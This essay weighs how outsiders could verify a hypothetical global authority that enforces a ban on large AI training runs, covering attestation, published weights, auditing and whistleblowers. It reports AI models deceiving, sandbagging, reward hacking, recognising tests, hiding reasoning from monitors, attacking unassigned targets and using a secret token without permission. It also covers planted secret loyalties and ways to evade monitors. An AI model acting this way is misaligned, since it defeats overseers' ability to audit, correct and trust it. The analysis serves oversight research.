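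Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, warned in a 1984 lecture that a compromised compiler could add a back door to a program while translating it. The compiler could also pass this behaviour on to any new compiler it translated. The back door would then survive without a trace in any source code, including the compiler's own. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from software they didn't create entirely themselves.

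The computer scientist David Wheeler later developed a test for whether a compiler has been tampered with. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from unrelated developers, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final binary will match the suspect compiler's binary exactly. A compromised compiler would pass only if the second compiler had been tampered with in the same way, so testers could use compilers from countries that distrust each other.

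The authority should also enter every release in an append-only log, so that it can't quietly give reviewers one binary and its own data centres another. Microsoft runs such a log for signed software, but the log can itself have faults. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) notes that the design in principle exposed the functions for managing the log's trusted computers alongside its ordinary service, though separate groups should use the two.

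### One attestation from chip to phone

A log of releases doesn't show which release a distant computer is running. Attestation fills this gap: the computer's hardware signs a statement about the program it is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The aim is to assure users that nobody else can read their data, including Apple's staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a chain of checks that begins in the factory:

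1. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. The main chip includes a security processor, the Secure Enclave, whose design is meant to stop anyone from copying out its secret keys.
2. After the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer monitors them. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys.
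3. When the server starts, the hardware allows only code that Apple has signed and takes a hash of that code, known as a measurement.
4. The server sends an attestation that links its measurements to an encryption key.
5. The user's iPhone checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in a public append-only log. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.
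6. Researchers download the software and compare it with the log.

The chain is strong because the phone does not send data to a server running unlisted software, even if Apple loaded that software itself.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that anyone with a suitable Mac can run a release in a simulated server, modify it and look for faults, and that Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious ones. Apple releases source code only for certain key components, so researchers have to study much of the system as machine instructions. This is slow, but it largely avoids Thompson's problem because they examine the binary itself.

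Other companies have relied more on auditors. Google had an external auditor validate the design of the first release of Private AI Compute, its similar service, and promised attestation mechanisms that would later allow deeper independent checks. Users of that release had to trust the auditor's judgement, whereas an iPhone checks each server before sending it anything.

### Who must still be trusted

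Apple fills nearly every role in the chain of verification for its own data centres. It designs the chips, certifies the servers, signs the software and writes the program on the phone that checks all this. A dishonest company in that position could defeat the system in several ways.

| Role | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Keep copies of secret keys and use them to sign false attestations |
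| Certificate issuer | Certify a fake server |
| Software signer | Approve a harmful release |
| Data centre operator | Tamper with the hardware |
| Author of the checking program | Accept attestations that should fail |

Apple has commissioned an independent examination of its controls for preparing and certifying servers. This makes a fake server less likely, but it doesn't deal with the other risks.

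In June 2026 Apple began to extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and Nvidia chips, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component there that could leak users' data depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one corrupt chip maker shouldn't be able to defeat it alone. Apple also keeps an append-only list of the machines. Google Cloud describes the software that runs the host machines as open source, but Apple keeps complete control over which software its devices will trust.

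The training-run authority could divide the roles further. It could buy chips from rival makers and let a court's engineers issue the certificates. Data centre owners, power companies and newspapers should do the checking on their own machines, using software they chose themselves. A power company's computer could then reject any shutdown order without a valid attestation.

Recent research gives reason for caution about the hardware. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published attacks on the security features of widely used server processors. With physical access to a machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys, which let them sign false statements about what code was running that looked genuine. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what these features are meant to prevent.

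That position is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring if the worry is a global enforcer, which would have its own machines in its own locked buildings for years. If phones check Apple's list of approved machines, a key from any other machine should be useless, but the list wouldn't help if the owner of a listed machine attacked that machine. Outsiders might have to inspect the enforcer's servers or keep some of them in buildings the enforcer doesn't control.

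*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) stresses that attestation can confirm which program is running but can't rule out flaws or back doors in it. An earlier version, *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024), suggests more openness as the remedy, and AMD, Intel and Arm have all published source code for some of the software built into their security features.

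Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's simulated server to find a flaw in the software that sets up each machine, for which he received $150,000. The official record, MITRE's *CVE 2026 20685* (2026), states that an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have been able to obtain sensitive information, and that Apple has fixed the flaw. A genuine attestation wouldn't have revealed the flaw to users, because the faulty code was part of Apple's approved release. But the researcher was able to find it because Apple had let outsiders examine the system.

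### False data, second systems and updates

Even if the code is sound, the binary matches it and the attestation is genuine, an official can give the program a false measurement, just as he could enter one in a log. The Stuxnet malware replayed recordings of normal readings to the monitoring system at an Iranian nuclear site while it ran centrifuges at speeds that damaged them.

Meters that sign their readings would make the figures harder to alter afterwards, but a signature can't show that someone connected the meter to the right cable. It would be safer to compare readings from separate meters belonging to the authority, the power company and the data centre's owner, because an official would then have to corrupt all three or explain why they disagreed.

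He could also leave the published program unchanged and use another system. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister. The telephone exchanges had built-in functions for lawful wiretaps. The intruders installed software that used these functions directly and hid the taps from the staff who managed the exchanges. Apple's attestations are meant to cover all the code on a server, which would make such an addition difficult, but they can't reveal a second server that nobody knows about.

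If power companies rejected orders without a valid attestation, they would also block orders from a second system. This check would not stop an official who persuaded someone to cut the supply by hand.

Updates are harder to control because the authority would need them to fix flaws. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of entering its measurements in the log, or sooner if relevant updates are available. If the authority allowed itself the full 90 days, it could install an altered program on 1 March, use it to close the critic's data centre, and restore the old version an hour later. Outsiders could see from the log at once that something had changed, but they might have to wait until 30 May to find out what the change was.

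The authority could instead publish every update 30 days before installing it. This would give reviewers time to read the changes but also show evaders any flaw that the authority hadn't yet fixed. Urgent repairs might need a separate procedure, in which outside engineers read the new code in private and sign it before any computer will run it. Once the code was public, anyone with the facts of a case could run the old and new versions on them. If only the temporary version would have closed the critic's data centre, the authority would have to justify the change or let her reopen it.

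## Why published model weights do not show what an AI enforcer will do

Some of the training-run authority's work is too complicated for a short program. The authority might train an AI model to read inspectors' reports, electricity records and tips, and to recommend which data centres to inspect or close. If it published the model's weights, and attestation confirmed that its computers were running them, outsiders would have an exact copy of the model it uses.

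People who inspect the published weights would still find it hard to predict what the model would do in a new case. They need to know its disposition, meaning what it would do across situations, including those in which nobody has observed it.

### Nobody wrote the rule

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) explains that AI models develop their behaviour by learning patterns in data. Training usually starts with random weights. The computer shows the model an example, compares the model's output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the examples and the method of adjustment, but nobody writes down the resulting rule.

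A person can understand a very small model by reading its weights. Such a model might multiply a site's electricity use by 3 and its chip deliveries by 2, add the results, and recommend an inspection if the total exceeds 10. A large model might have 100 billion weights. Reading one per second would take more than 3,000 years, and the reader would learn very little, because each weight contributes to many judgements and means almost nothing by itself.

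A model can learn a rule its makers never intended. If inspectors were harsher on the authority's critics in the past, a model trained on their decisions may learn to be harsher too. Its weights won't contain a line about critics that a reader could find and object to.

### What outsiders could do with the weights

Publication would still be useful in several ways:

- **Re-running a decision.** The owner of a closed data centre could give the model her case file and check that it really recommends closure. She would need the same software, settings and random numbers that the authority used.
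- **Testing at will.** Anyone could invent cases and try them without asking permission.
- **Comparing versions.** Outsiders could run old and new models on the same cases and see which decisions changed.
- **Studying the internals.** Researchers could examine the calculations inside the model as well as its answers.

The owner could also change one fact at a time. If the model recommends closing her site but not an identical site with an ally's name on it, she has strong evidence of favouritism.

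Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used edits like this to explain odd behaviour in AI models. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 model gave the wrong range for the numbers a piece of code would produce. The names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model, which made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b". The owner could get this kind of evidence without understanding how the model works, but she would have to guess which edit to try.

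Comparing versions works best when somebody tampered with a model late in development. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that an attacker may leave traces in the differences between weights, as well as in logs, training data and the history of changes to the code. But if every version has had the same bias from the start, comparing them won't reveal it.

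The same problem affects the proposal to preserve an AI constitution by storing the original model and using it to check its successors. This check would detect drift from the original, but not a fault the original already had.

### From test results to dispositions

The argument that testing can't establish a model's disposition goes like this:

1. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs the model might receive.
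2. The model may behave differently under some rare condition that the tests don't include.
3. The model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.
4. Good behaviour in tests therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

A limited number of tests can be enough, just as pollsters don't have to interview everyone. If 10,000 cases drawn at random from the authority's real work produce no bad decisions, outsiders can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of bad decisions is below 0.03 per cent, or three a year.

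Those three decisions could be very important, however. One might close the data centre of the main opposition newspaper just before an election.

Somebody could also plant bad behaviour that appears only under a condition testers won't find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is possible to plant behaviour in AI models that no efficient test can find. Despite Rice's theorem, the founders could insist on programs written to be easy to check, but nobody knows how to train a large AI model that meets this standard.

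Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misconduct substantial evidence either way about Astra's real character.

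Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute couldn't yet tell how much this belief affected Astra's behavior.

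Replaying real work is a good way to reduce the problem. OpenAI ran Astra on 54,218 tasks that its own staff had previously given to AI models, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in only 9.6 per cent of them. Outsiders with the weights could similarly replay the authority's old cases. They would control all of their copy's input, including the date. If that input exactly matched what the authority's copy had received, their copy could not distinguish the test from real use.

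Outsiders can check a past decision by replaying the case on the published model, but only if the authority logs the complete input. Otherwise an official could change the model's decisions by adding a secret phrase to live cases and leaving it out of the published files. Even with complete logs, outsiders can replay only cases that have already happened, so they could miss a rule that applies to a situation that hasn't come up yet.

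### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) uses the term "secret loyalties" for hidden agendas in AI systems. A system with a secret loyalty may pretend to put the law and the good of society first while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Outsiders such as foreign governments might plant one, but the report describes leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones.

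Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sophisticated secret loyalties from basic backdoors, in which a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. A model with such a loyalty would work out for itself when and how to help its master. They think current models lack the awareness and skill for this, but that models may acquire them fairly soon. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats the difference as a matter of degree, depending on how many situations activate the loyalty and how freely the model chooses what to do.

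Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

A corrupt head of the training-run authority could use a model loyal to him to abuse his power without changing a rule, forging a log entry or telephoning a power company. The model could rate his friends' data centres as slightly less suspicious than they are and his critics' as slightly more. Every recommendation would still come from the published weights, so the owner who re-ran her case would get the same answer as the authority.

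### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In the best-known experiment, published by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025, one team trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic graders used in its training and to conceal this. Four other teams then looked for the hidden objective. The three that had the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

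*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly in tests. In a trial round, auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which were sandbagging. The final round was harder because the honest models had distracting behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that studying the models' replies was not enough to identify the sandbagging ones.

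Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right.

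| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, with summaries from an automated auditor called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, with a tool that adjusts the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, with a helper that makes the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the investigator agent worse because it followed false leads. Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, but less than the best questioning methods did. The hardest group of models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had undergone the stronger training against confession. For this group, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable one might do better.

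The best of the questioning methods bypassed the usual format in which a user asks and an assistant answers. Anyone with the weights can do that, but companies don't always let other users do it, so a public chat window might not be enough.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran the experiment closest to the authority's case. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already showed signs of suitable views. The models showed this loyalty in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of those that didn't.

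They then tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts for each. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even if they knew what activated it. Those who knew the name found the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts with the best method. None of the methods worked on a version whose training data was almost 97 per cent harmless conversations, even when auditors knew the name.

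Auditors can also see loyalties that aren't there. When Petri had full information about what to look for, an untouched version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits, while the version with the planted loyalty did so in 40 per cent.

Outsiders investigating the authority would at least have some names to try, such as its senior officials and their business partners. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that these loyalties are easier to defend against than misbehaviour with no particular aim because they have a specific beneficiary. But the official who benefits might not be the obvious one, or might use a company not publicly linked to him.

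Checking the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations for suspicious content, and it identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though it was less precise at low proportions. At about 3 per cent, a sample of 100 has about a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one planted conversation. With only 250 planted documents among ten million, a sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them all, and auditors would have to search the entire collection. Auditors who had only the weights could neither sample the training data nor search it.

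The results of an audit also depend on how the auditors set it up. Petri uses one AI model to invent situations for the model under test and others to score its behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, in this case the use of unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, one model's average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of its behaviour in a related test. Across the experiment, most of the rise remained when the auditing model saw only a summary of what that test was about. Giving the auditing model real software as inspiration cut one average from 4.8 to 1.3.

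An authority that ran its own audits could keep trying different settings and publish the most flattering score. This is a good reason to let others test the model and rerun the audit with settings the authority didn't choose.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. If it succeeded completely, published weights would become much more like published code. Dario Amodei argued in a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that researchers had a realistic chance of developing something like a brain scan for AI, and he hoped it could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That same year, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubted that such methods would reliably find deception in advanced systems, but still thought they were worth using as one safeguard among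 several.

The evidence from 2026 is closer to Nanda's view. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into descriptions people can read. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did from the conversation alone, and this held for agents using models from three different companies.

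The tools often detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour it might affect, but they almost never connected the two. One tool identified the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that did change the behaviour. An auditor of the authority's model might similarly find that it represents the owner's political views while reading her file, without learning whether those views affected its recommendation.

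These negative results have limits. The predicting agents could read the models' internals but weren't allowed to change them, and changing them might reveal more about causes. In other experiments, the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a group of models trained to be secretly sceptical of AI regulation. An auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a tool that labels internal features.

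Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect, though, because training a model narrowly on one quirk tends to change a small, recognisable part of it. A bias learned from years of inspectors' decisions might be spread much more widely through the model.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Outsiders with the weights could read this reasoning for any case they ran. After several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation in July 2026, an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

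OpenAI's account of Astra shows that chains of thought can become worse evidence as models improve. Astra's were often shorter than its predecessor's and left out more of the information that would reveal misconduct. When researchers changed some health questions in a way that shifted Astra's answers, its reasoning supported those answers with what looked like independent grounds.

Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, among chains of thought of similar length. When told to think about something unrelated to a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

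OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a difficult task requires inside unrelated text. That is reassuring if a model has to plan something complicated, but favouritism may take hardly any reasoning. To protect an ally, the authority's model would only have to recognise a name and answer "no action".

Monitors did better when they could also see what Astra did. In one set of experiments, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage simulated company systems and hide this from the monitors. A specialised monitor that could see all of Astra's reasoning and actions, and had a low threshold for raising an alarm, caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading chains of thought.

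Astra's architecture, called a looped Transformer, also alarmed several safety experts. According to Fortune, they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and making their models' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI is confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it doesn't yet know what did.

### Published constitutions for AI models

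Since the weights don't contain a readable rule, the authority could publish a separate document setting out how its model is supposed to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) quotes Joe Carlsmith, one of the main writers of Claude's constitution, who defines such a document as "a description of the intended values and behavior for an AI system".

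Claude's constitution, published by Anthropic, explains at length why values such as honesty matter, while OpenAI's Model Spec pairs its principles with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. They also differ on some points, such as white lies. The Model Spec allows a few, and the constitution rules them out almost completely. Readers can learn these things from the documents in an afternoon, which they couldn't do from the weights.

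The companies also use the documents in training, so they are more than public relations. Anthropic says that training on its constitution improved Claude's behaviour and that the improvement survived later training. But a document can influence a model without determining every decision. When OpenAI replayed its staff's old tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, or 0.063 per cent. In one case, Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking for permission. At that rate, the authority's model would go wrong in about six of its 10,000 decisions a year.

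A constitution does make abuse easier to challenge. If the authority's document required the model to ignore an owner's politics, and an edited case file showed that the model didn't, officials couldn't claim the result was intended. If the document told the model to favour the authority's allies, people could object before anyone used the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company admits to but is much less useful against hidden ones.

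Someone also has to decide what the document means. McMullan and Frazier note that no independent body settles disputes over how to interpret the companies' constitutions. The authority might say that "ignore politics" doesn't apply to an owner whose political movement opposes the ban on large training runs. Publishing the text wouldn't restrain the authority much unless an outside court could reject this reading.

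### Public release or selected auditors

Publishing the weights would also help evaders. Suppose one in 100,000 ways of disguising an illegal training run would fool the model. An evader who tries them on the real authority will probably be caught long before he finds one that works. With his own copy of the model, he can secretly test ten disguises a second and expect to find one that works in about three hours.

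The authority could search for the same weaknesses and train the model to resist them, but it would be at the same disadvantage as the defender in Anderson's example of a system with a million bugs. Kerckhoffs's principle also implies that the authority shouldn't rely on keeping the model secret, because replacing it after a leak could take months of training, and a new model trained on similar data might share many of the old one's blind spots. The authority should therefore keep some random inspections that don't depend on the model.

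Releasing the weights is also irreversible. The authority could publish a corrected model, but it couldn't retrieve copies of the old one. If its own model had taken more than 10^27 operations to train, publishing the weights would give everyone the kind of system the ban is meant to control.

Letting selected auditors examine the weights on computers that prevent copying would avoid most of these drawbacks. The auditors could also see things that the authority couldn't publish, such as informants' reports in the training data. Forethought recommends that auditors looking for secret loyalties examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The experiments support this, because checking the data worked where questioning the model failed. A small group with access to all three would probably find more than the public could with the weights alone.

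The disadvantage is that everyone else has to trust the auditors. Policy Gradients points out a conflict of interest in the United States, where the only agencies in a position to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. The conflict would be worse if the authority chose its own auditors, because it could exclude anyone likely to test for loyalty to its chief. National courts could instead supply the auditors, as well as other cleared overseers. Every audit team should be free to choose its own tests and settings.

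Even good auditors couldn't certify the model's disposition. Banerjee and Aarne recommend preparing for this with AI control, which means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful actions on the assumption that it may be compromised. The authority could let the model recommend sites for closure but not close them. A short published program would reject any recommendation without a measurement above the legal limit, and a court would have to approve the rest. A model with a secret loyalty could then do little to a critic who had obeyed the law. It could still protect an ally by never recommending his site, so catching him would depend on the random inspections.

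## What is lost when AI replaces staff who could refuse or leak

An official who wants inspectors to skip an ally's data centre needs help. Somebody has to alter the inspection list, the inspectors have to stay away, and a clerk has to record a visit that never happened. Any of them might refuse, stall, testify in court or call a journalist, and an official who isn't sure of them all may decide not to try. If AI systems did these jobs, the official might not need anyone else's help.

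### Abuse that needs many hands

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. People's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has therefore limited what leaders can do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with its rule.

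The check provided by staff who can refuse or leak can be very slow, as two American scandals show. The US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, and withheld penicillin from them even after doctors knew in the 1940s that it cured the disease. Peter Buxtun, a service employee, exposed the experiment in 1972. At the FBI, at least 26 of 28 hair analysts gave misleading testimony. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the bureau's laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about its unsound methods, but they ignored him for years before he made the problem public.

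### Who exposes corporate fraud

The evidence about companies is better. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the exposure. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

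Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, more than the media (13 per cent), auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent), which is responsible for policing this kind of fraud. Employees often learn about wrongdoing through their ordinary work, whereas outsiders have to search for it. Employees' real share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't rule out secret tips from employees to journalists and others. But the sample contains only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how often employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

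Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower didn't give a name. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward.

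Employees seem more willing to expose fraud when they can be paid for it. Americans who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

A whistleblower at the training-run authority would probably face greater risks than one at a company. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, found refuge in Russia, but no country would be outside a global enforcer's reach.

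### A model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate how the number of people who know a secret affects its chance of getting out. Each of them has a small chance, p, of revealing it in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and one leak is enough to expose it. In a slightly simplified form, the chance that N people will expose a secret within t years is

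L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

Grimes estimated p from the syphilis experiment, the FBI scandal and PRISM, an NSA programme that Snowden revealed. He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million, based on the NSA's 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy. The FBI case gave the highest, 245 in a million, based on 500 staff and six years.

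Suppose the training-run authority abuses its power for five years and all 30,000 of its staff know. That gives 150,000 person-years in which someone could talk. If p is 4 in a million, the chance that nobody talks is 0.999996^150,000, or about 55 per cent, which leaves a 45 per cent chance of exposure. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller staffs and for the higher value of p.

| People who know | Exposure within five years, p = 4 in a million | Exposure within five years, p = 245 in a million |
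|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 5.8% | 97% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |

Grimes's own formula treats the yearly chance of a leak as a rate, and gives 43 per cent instead of 45 in the first row. It contained an error that matters when the number of people changes. After readers reported it in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula in *Correction* (2016) with one that adds up the risk over time.

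Suppose AI gradually replaces the authority's staff over five years, until only 30 of the 30,000 remain. The original formula uses only the final number and gives a 0.06 per cent chance of exposure. Adding up the risk year by year gives about 26 per cent. Former staff can also talk about what they saw, and may have less to lose. But they can't reveal anything that happens after they leave, so once only 30 staff remain, any new abuse would have only 30 potential witnesses.

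### How far to trust the numbers

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the true value of p, the yearly chance that any one participant exposes the secret, might be much lower. The cases also have little in common. Doctors published articles about the syphilis experiment in medical journals while it was going on, whereas Snowden took enormous personal risks to reveal files that few people could see.

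Another objection, from *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* (Dentith 2019), is that the model is about conspirators who give themselves away, but Buxtun, Whitehurst and Snowden were not conspirators. They found out what others were doing and objected. Hagen replies that they at least worked inside the institutions, so they were better placed than most people to find out. Abuse by the authority can therefore come to light through employees who have no part in it, if they work close enough to notice.

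The head counts create an error in the other direction. Grimes deliberately used the NSA's entire staff, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the same method would give an estimated chance of leaking about a hundred times higher for each of them. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the percentages in the table are little more than illustrations.

The comparison between a large staff and a small one is more reliable. If anything, it understates the danger, because it assumes that the last 30 people are as likely to talk as the average employee, but leaders who could choose whom to keep would keep the people they trusted most.

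A leak may also fail to convince anyone. Hagen gives examples of people who confessed to a part in famous assassinations without changing the official account. An append-only log would help a leaker prove a file is genuine. If an employee published a sealed case file and its opening key, anyone could check them against the commitment in the log.

### A workforce loyal to its leaders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove leaders' dependence on other people, because developers could make an entire AI workforce loyal to one person or a small group. This loyalty could be open rather than secret. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces government staff with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but he goes ahead.

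They don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make them respect the law and ethical norms. But leaders have an interest in obedient staff and often have the authority to insist on obedience. In an emergency, people can also rush a system into use before anyone has examined whom it obeys. Emergencies would be common at an authority whose job is to prevent catastrophe.

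In *AI and Civil Service Purges* (2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar argument about ordinary government. A president's order often has no real effect until public servants change what they do, and their number and long service slow that change. Written law always leaves some room for judgement, which many people now exercise. If AI did their work, a single instruction could turn a regulator's attention towards or away from any company. Schneier and Sanders accept that this could also help a new government do what voters had asked for.

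Human staff also force leaders to explain themselves. Davidson points out that people trying to centralise power need justifications their supporters can accept, which makes it harder for them to act brazenly. If the head of the authority wants 200 inspectors to avoid an ally's sites, he has to give them a reason, and some may remember it when it turns out to be false. With an AI workforce, he might only have to add a line to its instructions, without giving a reason.

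### A million copies of one model

Even if the authority ran far more copies of an AI model than the number of staff it replaced, the copies would not decide independently whether to refuse an order. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that they all obey is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Suppose instead that 1,000 copies of a model do the work, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is one that refuses this kind of order. The copies all have the same weights, so there is a 99 per cent chance that they all obey.

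Copies of a model can behave differently, because many systems choose their words partly at random and each copy may be working on a different case. If every copy had its own 1 per cent chance of refusing, about ten of the 1,000 would refuse. But the head of the authority could first try 100 versions of the order on a private copy, delete the record of each attempt, and then use a version that the copy never refused. He couldn't do this with people, because everyone who refused would remember what he had asked.

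The similarity between copies of a model can also be an advantage. An official with 30,000 human staff needs to find only a few who will break the law for him. If a model reliably refuses, he won't find a copy that complies, however many he asks. Replacing people with one model therefore turns many small risks into one large one, which makes it much more important that the model behaves correctly.

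Buying models from several developers, as Forethought recommends for military AI, would spread the risk. If a baseless closure needed approval from three models, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of approving it, it would pass one time in eight. It would pass more often if the models shared blind spots, which they might if their developers used similar training data. Requiring three approvals would also fail as a check if officials could send the case to the most compliant model instead.

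### AI staff that refuse unlawful orders

The natural response is to build AI staff that put the law above their leaders' orders, which legal scholars call law-following AI. Forethought recommends that developers make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone plan a coup, get around security measures or insert secret loyalties. Such a model could refuse illegal orders more readily than most employees, since it has no salary or family to protect.

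But it is hard to specify what such a model should do in unclear cases. Davidson and his co-authors ask how much legal risk it should accept, and whom it should obey when authorities disagree about what is legal. A model that refused every doubtful order would fail to stop dangerous training runs, while one that trusted its leaders' reading of the law would not constrain them. The founders of the training-run authority could name an outside court whose rulings the model must follow, and have the model refuse to carry out any closure the court hasn't approved.

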